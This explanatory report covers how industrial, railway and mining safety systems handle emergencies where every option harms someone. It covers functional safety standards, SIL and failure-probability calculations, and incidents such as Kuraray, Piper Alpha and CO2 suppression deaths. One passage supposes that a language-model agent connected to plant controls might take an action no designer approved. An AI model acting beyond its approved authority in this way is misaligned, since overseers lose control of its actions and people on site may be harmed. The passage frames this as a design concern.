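# How industrial and process-control AI should act in unavoidable-harm emergencies

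## When does an automated safety system face harm it cannot avoid?

Chemical plants, railways and mines rely on automated safety systems, which detect dangerous conditions and act without waiting for a person. These systems usually respond by stopping something. This usually works, because a closed valve or a stationary train can do little further damage, but sometimes it does not. In an *unavoidable-harm emergency*, every remaining option, including doing nothing, exposes someone to serious harm.

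Suppose gas pressure is rising in a steel vessel at a chemical plant. A valve can vent the gas, but the gas is flammable, so opening the valve would endanger two workers standing close to the outlet. If the valve stays shut, the vessel may burst and kill many people across the site. There is no time to move the workers or lower the pressure another way. The valve stays shut while the system waits for a supervisor's answer, so waiting carries the same risk as deciding not to vent.

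*Hazards Posed by Discharges from Emergency Pressure-Relief Systems*, a safety alert from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, describes emergency pressure relief as the last line of defence against a rupture. But the chemicals discharged by relief systems have also killed people. At Bhopal, India, in 1984, a runaway reaction raised the pressure in a storage tank, and the tank's relief system discharged toxic methyl isocyanate, which drifted over the city. An estimated 3,800 people died almost immediately. At a BASF plant in Cincinnati in 1990, a reactor's relief system released flammable chemicals into the plant, where they exploded, killing two workers and injuring 41 other people.

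### The parts of a safety system

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides a safety system into three parts. Sensors measure something, such as the pressure in a tank. A logic solver, typically an industrial computer, compares the measurement with a preset limit. Actuators then carry out a physical action, such as closing a valve or stopping a motor. A *safety function* is one defined protective action that these parts carry out together, such as closing a valve when the tank pressure passes its limit.

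A process plant also has a control system, which keeps the process within its normal range. The safety system acts only when a disturbance is too large for the control system to handle. Engineers give the two systems separate sensors, logic and actuators, because a fault in the control system may have caused the danger. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes two kinds of protection within the safety system. A trip detects that the process has passed a safe limit and takes action. An interlock blocks a command, from an operator or the control system, that might create a hazard. If a safety function depends on an operator doing something, HSE counts that operator as part of the safety system.

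Railways do not make this separation. Every ordinary train movement could end in a collision if the signalling were wrong, so, as Lundteigen explains, the equipment that runs the traffic is also the equipment that protects it. Mines use both arrangements. The main equivalents are these:

| Equipment | Typical input | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown (plants) | Fire, leaking gas, a push-button | Closes valves, cuts main power, removes ignition sources |
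| Interlocking (railways) | Positions of trains and rail switches | Clears a route only when the track is free and the switches are locked |
| Automatic train protection (railways) | Signals ahead, train speed | Brakes a train that passes a red signal or fails to slow for one |
| Collision avoidance (mines) | People or vehicles near a moving machine | Warns the driver, then slows or stops the machine |
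| Ventilation control (mines) | Methane, smoke, airflow | Adjusts fans, or cuts power to machinery when gas builds up |

Automatic train protection in the United States is usually positive train control. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Positive Train Control Systems* (2016) requires it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movement through a wrongly set main-line switch. Slowing or stopping the train prevents all four, so stopping is closer to a universal answer on railways than in any other setting.

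### Harm, risk and the safe state

A hazard is a potential source of harm, according to the entry *hazard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), an electrical standards body. Methane in a mine is a hazard whether or not it ever ignites. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The meaning of "harm" is less settled. Electropedia's *harm* (2013) includes damage to property or the environment. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), the first edition of IEC 61508, defines harm more narrowly as injury to people, including injury that results from damage to property or the environment. The narrower definition is the useful one for identifying unavoidable-harm emergencies. A sudden stop commonly ruins product or strains equipment, so almost any emergency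 shutdown would qualify under the wider definition.

A *safe state* is the condition to which a safety function brings the equipment, such as stopped or depressurised. IEC defines it as the state in which safety is achieved, and defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The US train-control rule is stricter and defines a safe state as one that cannot cause death, injury or damage when the system fails. In the venting case, the vessel has no safe state under the railway definition, because either position of the valve can kill, but it may have one under IEC's definition if somebody has judged the danger to the two workers acceptable. An engineering document that lists "vent open" as the safe state can therefore rest on a decision about who may be put at risk, even if nobody described it that way.

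Which state is safe depends on the equipment. Lundteigen gives shutdown as the usual safe state for oil and gas facilities, but some chemical plants must keep running until a reaction is complete, a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft must fly on to an airport. IEC adds that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. According to HSE, a passive action, such as cutting the power, needs very little to succeed, whereas an active one, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction, depends on electricity and other supplies that the same emergency may interrupt.

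Sometimes no single state is safe in every situation. Lundteigen advises choosing the state that is safe in the most critical operating mode. This is sensible when a designer can pick only one, but the designer accepts in advance that the equipment will do the wrong thing in some other mode. Lundteigen gives the example of a car airbag, whose safe state is "released". If it releases by mistake on the road, the driver may lose control.

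A *fail-safe default* is the action a system takes when power, signals or its own parts fail. For example, a spring can close a shutdown valve when the power fails. On railways, a current runs through the rails to a relay, and the signal can show "proceed" only while the relay is energised. If a train's wheels divert the current or a broken rail interrupts it, the relay drops out and the signal goes to its most restrictive setting. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (2026) require this arrangement on US railways and forbid designs in which a failed lamp makes a signal look less restrictive than intended.

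Such defaults cover only the faults that somebody foresaw. Rust or sand on the rail can stop a train's wheels from diverting the current, which leaves the train undetected. US rules require railways to take other precautions wherever they know of the problem. The IEC deliberately left "fail safe" out of its 1998 standard. It reasoned that the concept may have value for fairly simple equipment with well-defined ways of failing, but that the standard also had to cover far more complex electronics. Engineers, including Lundteigen, still use the term for individual devices.

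### Three situations that look the same

In a control room, it is easy to confuse an unavoidable-harm emergency with a situation where a safe option exists but is expensive, where one existed earlier but no longer does, or where nobody knows whether the danger is real. An accident at the Kuraray America chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, had elements of all three.

On 19 May 2018, Kuraray was restarting a reactor after maintenance. Pressure climbed until a spring-loaded relief valve opened and released ethylene, a flammable gas, through a horizontal pipe towards contractors working nearby. The gas caught fire, probably from their welding, and 23 workers were injured. The CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) describes the sequence. The relief valve could only open towards the contractors or stay shut on an overpressured reactor, which matches the venting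 case almost exactly, but the plant as a whole had other options.

One safe option was to send more gas through a separate line from the reactor to a flare, which burns off waste gas safely. Operators sent some gas that way but held back because an environmental permit limited the vapour they could send to the flare, and one of them told investigators that exceeding the limit meant a fine. A fine is not serious harm to a person, so the operators did not have to choose whom to endanger. If the extra vapour had threatened the health of people living near the plant, using the flare would have been a *risk transfer*, because it would have lowered the contractors' risk by raising the neighbours'.

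Kuraray had other options earlier. The reactor's second and more serious high-pressure alarm sounded at 9:01, and the relief valve opened at 10:28. In those 87 minutes Kuraray could have cleared the area of contractors, who weren't needed for the startup, and the CSB concluded that it should have. The operators also had a larger emergency valve to the flare, but Kuraray restricted its use and gave them no procedure for when to open it. They opened it only after the fire had started.

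A missed chance to prevent harm can lead to a true unavoidable-harm emergency once time runs out, even if the harm was avoidable an hour before. Such emergencies are arguably failures of preparation, since a plant that follows the CSB's standing advice to pipe relief discharges to a place where they cannot hurt anyone avoids the dilemma altogether. But a system that has to open or close a valve must act in the plant as it stands, whatever the owners should have built. Kuraray probably never reached such an emergency, since the emergency valve remained usable until shortly before the release.

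The danger was also unclear to the operators. This reactor's relief valve was set to open at 740 pounds per square inch, while the valves on the plant's other three reactors were set at 1,150. The operator who took over when the pressure was 703 pounds thought the valve was set to about 1,100, and his colleague had also forgotten that it was set lower than the others. Meanwhile, the control system was producing about 160 alarms an hour. When people are unsure whether a danger is real, the right response is often to check, or to take a precaution that hurts nobody. For example, if a mine truck's radar detects something that could be a person or a rock, and the truck can stop without endangering anyone, its designers don't need a rule for distributing harm.

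A situation can meet the definition even when the harm is uncertain. The two workers by the vent might escape unhurt, and the vessel might hold, but the case still counts because each option puts someone in serious danger. It would not count if an option available in the time left kept everyone out of serious danger.

### Who makes the choice, and when

Most safety systems run *fixed logic*, in which the same inputs always produce the same action. The restricted programming languages that IEC lists for industrial controllers include ladder diagrams, which imitate relay wiring, and Boolean expressions built from AND, OR and NOT. A typical rule closes an inlet if the pressure exceeds a limit. The rule doesn't include any comparison of one person's danger with another's. People made any such comparison earlier, when they chose the limit, the valve and the direction of the outlet pipe, and specified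 how reliably the safety function had to work.

Lundteigen describes a Norwegian railway signalling system, first installed in 1994 and still in use, in which two controllers must agree before a signal turns green, but either one can cancel the green. The designers considered a wrongly green signal worse than a wrongly red one, and they built that judgement into the wiring, so it applies to every train.

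The relevant decisions at Kuraray stretched over 32 years. The company completed the unit in 1986, when industry guidance already called for aiming flammable discharges vertically upward. In 2013 an engineering firm proposed sending the reactor's relief discharge to a flare, but Kuraray did not do so. Two years later the company's hazard-review team recommended studying how ethylene releases might affect workers and making the emergency valve open automatically at high pressure. Management declined the study and scheduled the valve change in time for the 2018 restart, then postponed it to 2019. During the restart, operators switched off an interlock that would have cut the flow of ethylene into the reactor. The relief valve, which was operated by a spring and had no electronics, then worked as designed.

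With *machine learning*, a newer kind of automation, people decide less in advance. A model fitted to data estimates or predicts a quantity, such as the probability that a radar echo is a person or the pressure a vessel will reach in ten minutes. Fixed logic can then act on that number. Designers still choose the action and the threshold that triggers it, but nobody writes the rule that turns sensor readings into the number. An error in that rule can trigger the wrong action or prevent the right one.

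A *language-model agent* is a program built around a model trained on large amounts of text. Given a goal, it plans a series of steps and carries them out by issuing commands through other software. If connected to a plant's controls, such an agent might avoid the harm in the venting case in a way no designer had listed, for instance by warning the two workers over the radio while opening a line to the flare. It might equally take an action no designer would have approved. An engineer can work out years ahead what fixed logic will do to the two workers at a given pressure reading, but may not know what an agent will do until it acts. This difference affects what such systems should be allowed to decide.

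## How do functional safety standards settle the action in advance?

Engineers can predict what fixed logic will do because functional safety standards require them to write down and justify its action before anyone switches the equipment on. *Functional safety* is the part of a plant's safety that depends on its safety systems working correctly. The main standard, IEC 61508, has seven parts and covers safety systems with electrical or electronic components in any industry.

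### The life cycle, applied to the venting case

IEC 61508 sets a fixed order for the work, called the *safety life cycle*, from the first concept to decommissioning. The pressure vessel with two workers near its vent can illustrate the main steps.

The team starts with *hazard and risk analysis*, asking what could go wrong, how often and how badly. Suppose a blocked outlet would raise the pressure until the vessel burst. The team expects a blockage about once a century, and the company will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years, so the risk has to fall by a factor of 200. IEC's *Examples of methods for the determination of safety integrity levels* (2025), a draft of Part 5, calls this gap the "necessary risk reduction".

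In the next step, *allocation*, the team divides the risk reduction between safety systems and other measures, such as a stronger vessel. If one safety function has to provide the whole factor of 200, it may fail on no more than one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005. The team converts that probability into a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4, which here is SIL 2. IEC doesn't fix the SIL of any function or prescribe a method for choosing it, so two companies with identical vessels can arrive at different SILs if they tolerate different risks.

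The team then settles the action by writing a specification for each safety function. According to Lundteigen, the requirements cover the function's main task, the event that triggers it, the state it enters when power or signals fail, how fast and how reliably it must work, what it must withstand (a fire, for example) and what operators have to do. For the vessel, the core of the specification might be "open the vent within ten seconds when pressure passes 12 bar", with no mention of the two workers.

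During *design*, engineers choose equipment and write software to match the specification. They can estimate how often a sensor breaks down, but IEC accepts that nobody can generally put a probability on *systematic* failures, such as those caused by entering the wrong pressure limit. It prescribes working methods to prevent these failures, and a company that has met all the requirements may claim to have reached its target. A SIL is therefore based partly on hardware calculations and partly on evidence that the work was done carefully.

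*Validation* checks the installed system against the specification. *Operation* follows and can last 15 to 30 years by Lundteigen's estimate, with regular tests, repairs and new calculations as failure data come in. If the designers assumed an empty yard beside the vessel's vent and somebody puts a workshop there later during operation, the vent will still pass its tests even though the specified action is no longer the right one.

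### Plants, railways and mines

Most industries use their own version of IEC 61508. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of IEC 61511, applies the standard to process plants. A manufacturer often certifies a pressure sensor to IEC 61508, and the plant's engineers follow IEC 61511 when they build the sensor into a safety function.

European railways use EN 50126, which sets out a life cycle for reliability, availability, maintenance and safety. They also use EN 50129, which covers electronic signalling and requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Signalling has to meet SIL 4. Lundteigen explains that the signalling system alone is responsible for showing a green light or moving a rail switch, whereas process plants divide protection among several independent layers, each of which usually needs only SIL 1 or 2.

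ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earth-moving. It is a machinery safety standard, not a mining edition of IEC 61508, but like IEC 61508 it bases the choice of protective measures on risk assessment.

As of December 2026, the current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. IEC (2026) closed the final vote on Part 1 of the third edition on 13 November and lists it as still in development. IEC closed voting on Part 2, which will add requirements on failures with a shared cause, on the same day. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new Part 1 has more detailed requirements on staff competence and the independence of those who check the work, and clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence.

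IEC 61511 has no new edition. A listing from IEC (2026), dated 30 June 2026, offers ["IEC 61511:2026 SER"], all parts, at 1,411 pages. The listing doesn't itemise its contents, but they are almost certainly the existing parts, which date from 2016 to 2020, because IEC (2026) used the same name in February for a discounted pack of those parts.

### Safety integrity levels

Lundteigen's *Reliability Analysis* reproduces the bands below from IEC 61508. The middle column is for functions that have to respond to a real danger no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The right-hand column is for functions that act more often or continuously, such as railway signalling.

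| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The standard needs two measures because some safety functions act only occasionally and others work all the time. A broken vent does no harm until the pressure rises, so the standard measures the chance that it is broken at that moment. For a signalling system, which protects trains all the time, it measures how often the system fails. SIL 4 allows such a system to fail dangerously roughly once in 11,000 to 114,000 years of running.

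Lundteigen notes that the exact reasons for these boundaries aren't publicly documented. The scale's lower limit is 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, because IEC considers this about the best anyone can achieve with relatively complex equipment.

### How often will it fail to act?

If the cable to a pressure sensor breaks, the system can detect the fault and raise an alarm. But if dirt plugs the narrow tube between the sensor and the vessel, the sensor may keep reporting a normal pressure, and nobody will discover the blockage until the next test or emergency. Engineers call this a *dangerous undetected failure*.

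Suppose a sensor has such failures at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and technicians test it once a year, so that the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. Just after a test the chance that the sensor has failed is zero. It climbs almost in a straight line to λτ, or 0.00876, just before the next test. The average is half of that:

PFD ≈ λτ / 2 = 0.00438

PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. The result is in the SIL 2 band. Faults that the system detects by itself barely change it. With ten times as many of them, each repaired in eight hours, Lundteigen gets 0.00447. However, the average doesn't show how the probability rises between tests. With a sensor twice as prone to failure, the average would still be in the SIL 2 band, but the probability would be in the SIL 1 band for most of the second half of every year. IEC suggests that companies with long test intervals may want to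 limit the peak as well.

The 0.00438 covers only the sensor. The whole function also needs a logic solver and a valve, and when failure probabilities are small, they add up. A valve as likely to fail as the sensor would bring the total to 0.0088, which is still SIL 2 but misses the vessel's target of 0.005. So the team might install more sensors and combine their outputs by voting.

In *one-out-of-two* voting, either of two sensors can open the vent. The function fails only if both have failed, and if they fail independently the average probability is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.000026. That would be good enough for SIL 4. In reality, the same dirt can plug both tubes and the same technician can miscalibrate both sensors. The usual way to allow for these *common-cause failures* is to assume that a fraction β of all failures disables every sensor at once. With β at 5%:

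PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2 = 0.000023 + 0.000219 = 0.000242

This result is SIL 3, about 18 times better than one sensor but nine times worse than if the sensors failed independently. Shared causes account for 90% of the remaining failure probability. Adding a third sensor, with any one of the three able to open the vent, only lowers that probability to 0.000219.

*Two-out-of-three* voting opens the vent when any two of three sensors agree. The same method gives ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2, or 0.000288, which is also SIL 3. This figure may be slightly too low. A shared cause that disables only two of the three sensors is enough to defeat the vote, so a Norwegian method called PDS doubles the common-cause term, which raises the figure to about 0.0005.

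The result depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. Engineers take it from handbooks that rest largely on expert judgement, or from checklists that award points for measures such as routing the cables separately. Typical values run from 1% to 10%. The same pair of sensors could therefore be rated at 0.00007, inside the SIL 4 band, if β is set at 1%, or at 0.00046, outside it, if β is set at 10%.

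Sensors are often not the weakest part of a safety function. Lundteigen works through an example with three voting sensors, one logic solver and two valves, either of which is sufficient. The total probability of failure on demand is 0.00075 without common-cause failures and 0.0022 with them. Lundteigen places both figures in SIL 2, but the first is low enough for SIL 3. The valves account for about two-thirds of the 0.0022.

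### How often will it act needlessly?

A safety function can also act when there is no danger, which is called a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand give formulas for the rate of these trips in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. If either of two sensors can open the vent, a fault in either can open it by mistake, so the rate is double that of a single sensor. If both sensors have to agree, a fault in one does not open the vent, and nearly all the remaining spurious trips come from causes that affect both sensors.

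Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading once in a million hours, the same rate as its dangerous failures, and β is again 5%. The table adds *two-out-of-two* voting, in which both sensors must read high before the vent opens.

| Voting | Chance of missing a real danger | One spurious trip every |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.0044 | 114 years |
| One out of two | 0.00024 | 57 years |
| Two out of two | 0.0085 | 2,280 years |
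| Two out of three | 0.00029 | 2,280 years |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose whether to reduce missed dangers or needless trips. Letting either sensor trigger a trip (one-out-of-two voting) cuts missed dangers to about a thirty-fifth of the figure when both must agree (two-out-of-two), but produces 40 times as many needless trips. The Norwegian railway signals, where either of two controllers can cancel a green, use one-out-of-two voting to stop trains. Two-out-of-three voting gets most of both benefits but requires buying and maintaining a third sensor.

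These figures probably overstate the benefit of the voting schemes. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the standard checklist for β may not suit spurious trips, since sticking can keep a valve from closing but doesn't make one close too early. They also distinguish false demands, such as sunlight that sets off a fire detector or a real flame from welding. If all the sensors detect the same flame, they will all vote to trip.

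A needless trip can cause harm. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that shutting down and restarting stresses equipment, that start-up is itself hazardous, and that frequent false alarms erode confidence in the system. A trip can also create danger directly, for example if a valve on the outlet of an oil and gas separator closes without warning. These harms are one reason a higher SIL doesn't always mean more safety, as Lundteigen argues.

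### How long does the system have?

A reliable safety function can still act too late. *Process safety time* is the interval between a failure in the process or its control system and the harmful event, if the safety function doesn't act. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, quotes the IEC's definition and adds that the figure isn't particularly useful by itself. One difficulty is that the interval starts at the failure, while the safety function starts only when a measurement crosses its limit.

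Suppose the vessel would burst 120 seconds after its outlet blocked. The budget might look like this:

- The pressure takes 50 seconds to reach the limit, leaving 70.
- The sensor and logic solver take 2 seconds, and the valve takes 8 to open.
- The pressure keeps rising for another 10 seconds before the vent overtakes the inflow.

The system needs 20 of the 70 seconds, so a second measurement, a warning to the two workers or a call to a supervisor would have to fit into the remaining 50. The team could gain time by lowering the pressure limit, but the limit would then be closer to normal operating pressures, and ordinary fluctuations would set off the vent more often.

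Spare time can also prevent needless trips. Gould describes a heat and power project at a British refinery, where losing the water spray that cools the steam could overheat an existing steam system. An immediate trip could have shut the plant down before the control system could recover. Engineers simulated how the temperature would rise and worked out how much time each failure left, which made a delay acceptable. They found that a time-delayed trip with two set points would let the control system deal with the milder failures without weakening the protection against severe ones.

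### Does the method count harm done by the safety function?

The safety integrity level (SIL) calculation doesn't settle the action in advance, because the probability of failure on demand has no term for harm done by a function that works. If an outlet blocks and the vent opens on time, the function has succeeded, even if the gas ignites and burns two workers.

IEC 61508 treats spurious trips similarly. In the passage Lundteigen and Rausand quote, it classes a failure as "safe" if the failure makes the safety function operate spuriously and puts the equipment into its safe state. If the specification defines "vent open" as the safe state, a vent that opens by mistake beside two workers counts as a safe failure.

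This can distort a design. With one sensor, the vessel would burst because of a missed reading about once in 23,000 years. Adding a second sensor in a one-out-of-two vote reduces that to about once in 410,000 years and raises the SIL band from 2 to 3, but it also adds one needless release every 114 years. The second sensor therefore prevents one burst for roughly every 210 needless releases it causes, so it reduces total harm only if a burst is more than about 210 times as bad as a needless release. The SIL doesn't show whether a burst is that much worse, though it may well be for a vessel that could kill many people.

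Engineers could include the vent in the life cycle's hazard and risk analysis. IEC excludes hazards from the safety equipment itself, but its example is electric shock, whereas a cloud of vented gas is a consequence of the safety action. The vent is easy to overlook because, as Lundteigen explains, the analysis starts from the plant and its control system before anyone has added protection. Someone has to analyse the plant again with the vent in it.

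IEC 61511 is more explicit for process plants. It requires the specification to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard together, such as several vessels relieving into one flare. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, the standard also requires designers to estimate the spurious trip rate and take it into account, but doesn't specify how.

### Does it say whose risk may be raised?

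An annex on risk in the draft of Part 5 comes closest, but it gives guidance rather than requirements. IEC explains there that tolerable risk depends on the severity of the injury, the number of people exposed, and how long and how often they are exposed, and that those people's views are an important factor. The actual number comes from the law and the company's own criteria.

The annex describes two kinds of limit. An *individual risk* target caps the yearly risk to the most exposed employee from all work activities combined, and each safety function gets a share of that total. The target for members of the public is normally stricter. A *societal risk* target limits how often accidents may kill a given number of people, and it is usually stricter for larger numbers of deaths.

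The societal target favours opening the vent, since a burst that kills 20 people must be rarer than a release that kills two. The individual targets make it easier to justify a vent that points at workers than one that points at neighbours. But these passages set ceilings on risk, and contain no rule about moving risk from one person to another below those ceilings. A design that raises the two workers' risk to protect everyone else is acceptable if the workers stay under their ceiling, whether or not anyone consulted them.

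The ceilings also apply to yearly averages. The one-out-of-two design has one genuine release a century and one needless release every 57 years. If a worker spends 1% of the year beside the outlet, and a release there would be fatal half the time, the worker's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 7,000, well below a company ceiling of 1 in 1,000. But if the pressure passes its limit while the worker is at the outlet, the risk is 1 in 2. The specification still requires the vent to open, because the team made that decision years earlier based on the average risk to a hypothetical worker who was usually elsewhere.

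## When does stopping or shutting down hurt people?

In the venting case, the safety action injures people because it releases flammable gas beside them. Shutting equipment down can injure people in less obvious ways, since the machine may have been carrying them away from danger, or somebody may have to enter a dangerous area to restart it. These default actions work most of the time, and their designers usually had good reasons for them. They fail when an emergency makes an assumption behind them false, such as the assumption that passengers can safely get off a stationary train.

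### A burning train in a tunnel

If a burning train stops in a tunnel, passengers who get off have to walk through trapped smoke, whereas on open track they can get off into fresh air. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014) requires new railway tunnels longer than 1 km to have either exits to the surface at least every 1,000 metres or passages to a neighbouring tunnel tube at least every 500 metres. The walkway beside the track can be as narrow as 80 centimetres. If the train stops next to a surface exit and the fire blocks that exit, passengers may have to walk a kilometre to the next one, which takes about 17 minutes at one metre per second.

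Under the regulation, a train with a defect that could affect its running must therefore stop before it enters a tunnel. If something goes wrong inside, the driver should instead leave the tunnel or continue to the next *evacuation and rescue point*, where passengers can get off and firefighters have a water supply.

This works only if a burning train can keep moving. Train brakes generally apply themselves when they lose air pressure or power, so a fire that damaged a pipe or cable could stop the train anywhere. The EU's separate rules for locomotives and passenger trains require manufacturers to show that a train can still run during a fire (EUR-Lex, 2025). Category A trains are for lines where the tunnels, or the gaps between rescue points, are no longer than 5 km, and the trains' brakes must keep working for 4 minutes. Category B trains may use any tunnel. Their brakes and motors must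 keep working for 15 minutes at 80 km/h or more, and new tunnels built for them need rescue points no more than 20 km apart.

At 80 km/h a train covers 5.3 km in 4 minutes and 20 km in 15 minutes. If a fire starts just after a category B train has passed one rescue point, the train can only just reach the next at that speed. If it stops for three minutes while the driver finds out what has happened, it can cover only 16 km in the remaining 12 minutes.

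If pulling the passenger alarm always applied the brakes, a passenger who saw flames while the train was in a tunnel could strand everyone there. EU rules let the driver prevent this. Away from platforms, the brakes apply automatically only if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm within about ten seconds, and the driver can override the braking at any time. At a platform, or while the train is leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes directly and the driver can't cancel the braking until the train has stopped, presumably because a door may have trapped someone.

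The direct stop also applies again, wherever the train is, if the alarm system breaks down or the crew have switched it off. This default is sensible on most of the network, where an unnoticed alarm is worse than a needless stop, but bad if there is a fire in a long tunnel.

Once a train has stopped, an open door can prevent it from moving again. Passengers must be able to open the doors in an emergency when the train is moving at less than 10 km/h, and an interlock cuts power to the motors while any door is open, so one passenger can immobilise a burning train. EU rules require a manual override that lets the driver move off with a door open in exceptional situations. But if people are climbing down at that moment, the driver has to endanger either them or everyone still on board.

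The European Commission warns that, even without a fire, an unplanned stop of more than ten minutes in a tunnel can lead to panic and an uncontrolled evacuation that exposes people to other dangers there.

Driving on isn't always the right response to a fire. In its scenario, the Commission assumes that passengers on a category B train can move to a part of the train that protects them from the flames and smoke, and it leaves the driver to act according to local circumstances. An automated train would need data on those circumstances, including its position, the distance to the next rescue point and which carriage is burning.

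### Piper Alpha's fire pumps

The fire pumps on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, could start automatically and draw in large amounts of seawater, which would have endangered any diver near the intakes. Occidental, which ran the platform, therefore switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the sea. Macleod and Richardson report in *Piper Alpha* that diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time.

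The pump intakes were dangerous to divers. One had sucked in a diver a few years earlier, though he survived. Grilles over the intakes stopped anyone from entering the pipes, but the suction could still pull in and seriously injure a diver within about five metres. Other platforms stayed in close contact with their divers and overrode the pumps only when someone was working near an intake, which was rare. So for most of the hours that Piper Alpha's pumps were on manual, the setting probably protected nobody.

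A fire-protection audit had recommended ending the practice in 1983. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the practice was unique to Piper Alpha and criticised Occidental for keeping it despite the recommendation (Vielvoye, 1990).

At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, a leak of perhaps 30 kg of condensate, a liquid consisting mainly of propane, exploded on the platform. The blast wrecked the control room and started an oil fire. To start a pump on manual, someone had to use a switch next to it, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Two men put on breathing apparatus and set out for the pumps, and nobody saw them again. Smoke and flames kept everyone else away, so the pumps stayed off and no water from the platform's own system reached the fires. Occidental had assumed that someone could always reach the pumps, but a large fire was the event most likely to prevent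 that.

Nobody knows how much the water would have helped. Twenty minutes after the explosion, the oil fire ruptured a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform, Tartan, releasing about three tonnes of gas per second. Macleod and Richardson believe the platform was doomed from then on. They don't think water could have put out the oil fire, but it might have cooled the pipeline enough to prevent the rupture or delay it significantly. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two crew members of a rescue boat.

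However, the water might never have reached the fire. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, says the explosion may have destroyed the pipes that distributed the water. According to Vielvoye, Cullen found that scale would have blocked a substantial number of the spray heads even if the system had started. Cullen called this a long-standing problem, but Occidental had not finished replacing the pipes. Keeping the pumps on manual therefore deprived the crew of a chance to cool the pipes, but the evidence doesn't show that automatic pumps would have saved the platform.

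The same fire also shows why stopping is usually the right default. Tartan and a third platform, Claymore, kept pumping oil into a shared export line after the explosion. A valve on Piper Alpha had apparently failed to close tightly, so their oil flowed backwards onto the burning platform. Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines earlier would probably have made a difference.

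### Gas that puts out fires and suffocates people

Some fire suppression systems flood a room with carbon dioxide, which displaces the oxygen a fire needs. They are common in ships' engine rooms and in rooms full of electrical equipment, where water would do damage. Putting out a fire usually takes a concentration of at least 34%. At concentrations above 17%, a person can lose consciousness and die within about a minute, so a system that works as specified can kill anyone still in the room.

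The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000) lists 62 accidents with carbon dioxide systems, in which 119 people died and 152 were injured. Of these, 51 accidents and 72 deaths had occurred since 1975. The count is old and probably incomplete, because it includes only accidents the agency could find records of. The report also gives no matching figure for people the systems saved from fires, so it can't show whether they do more harm than good.

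The EPA found that the largest cause of death and injury was accidental exposure during maintenance or testing. This makes sense because maintenance brings people into the room and can also set off a discharge by disturbing detectors, wiring or valves, so the gas is most likely to escape by mistake when someone is there.

The usual safeguards are an alarm, a delay and a lockout. The alarm warns people to leave, and the delay holds back the gas long enough for them to get out. The lockout is a valve that a worker closes by hand before entering, so that no gas can reach the room whatever the detectors and electronics do. Closing it also leaves the room without automatic fire protection. Occidental made the same trade-off with its pumps, but a lockout should last only as long as someone is inside.

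### When is it right to act?

Suppose a detector in a machinery room signals a fire, and the safety system can flood the room with carbon dioxide. Let p be the probability that the fire is real. Let H be the number of deaths to expect if it is real and nothing is done, and A the number to expect from the discharge itself. Doing nothing leads to p × H expected deaths. Discharging leads to A, whether or not there was a fire, as long as the gas always puts out a real one. The system should therefore act when

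p × H > A

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one alarm in five is real and that a fire left alone kills 0.3 people on average, mostly elsewhere in the building. There is a 5% chance that somebody is in the room, and a 90% chance that the gas would kill them if so.

- Doing nothing: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 expected deaths
- Discharging: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 expected deaths

Discharging the gas is better, but only slightly, and a small change in any of the numbers can reverse the answer. The break-even value of p is A divided by H, or 0.15, so the system should hold the gas back if fewer than 15% of alarms are real. It should also hold back if the chance that someone is in the room is above 6.7%.

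The rule also needs adjusting if the action doesn't always work. If the gas puts out only 70% of fires, it prevents 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042 deaths per alarm, which is less than the 0.045 it causes. Blocked spray heads, like those on Piper Alpha, similarly weaken the case for acting.

The 5% is the most doubtful number. It might be a fair average over the year, but the rule depends on the chance that someone is in the room when the alarm sounds. If maintenance work causes many of the false alarms, that chance could be 25%. The discharge would then cause 0.225 expected deaths, almost four times as many as doing nothing. Similarly, the worker beside the vent outlet had a low average risk over the year but a 1 in 2 risk at the moment of release.

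An evacuation delay changes the calculation much more than better estimates of p would. Suppose an alarm sounds 30 seconds before the discharge and gets nine out of ten people out of the room. In those 30 seconds a real fire grows, which costs an extra 0.02 deaths per fire. The expected deaths per alarm are now

(0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.02) = 0.0045 + 0.004 = 0.0085

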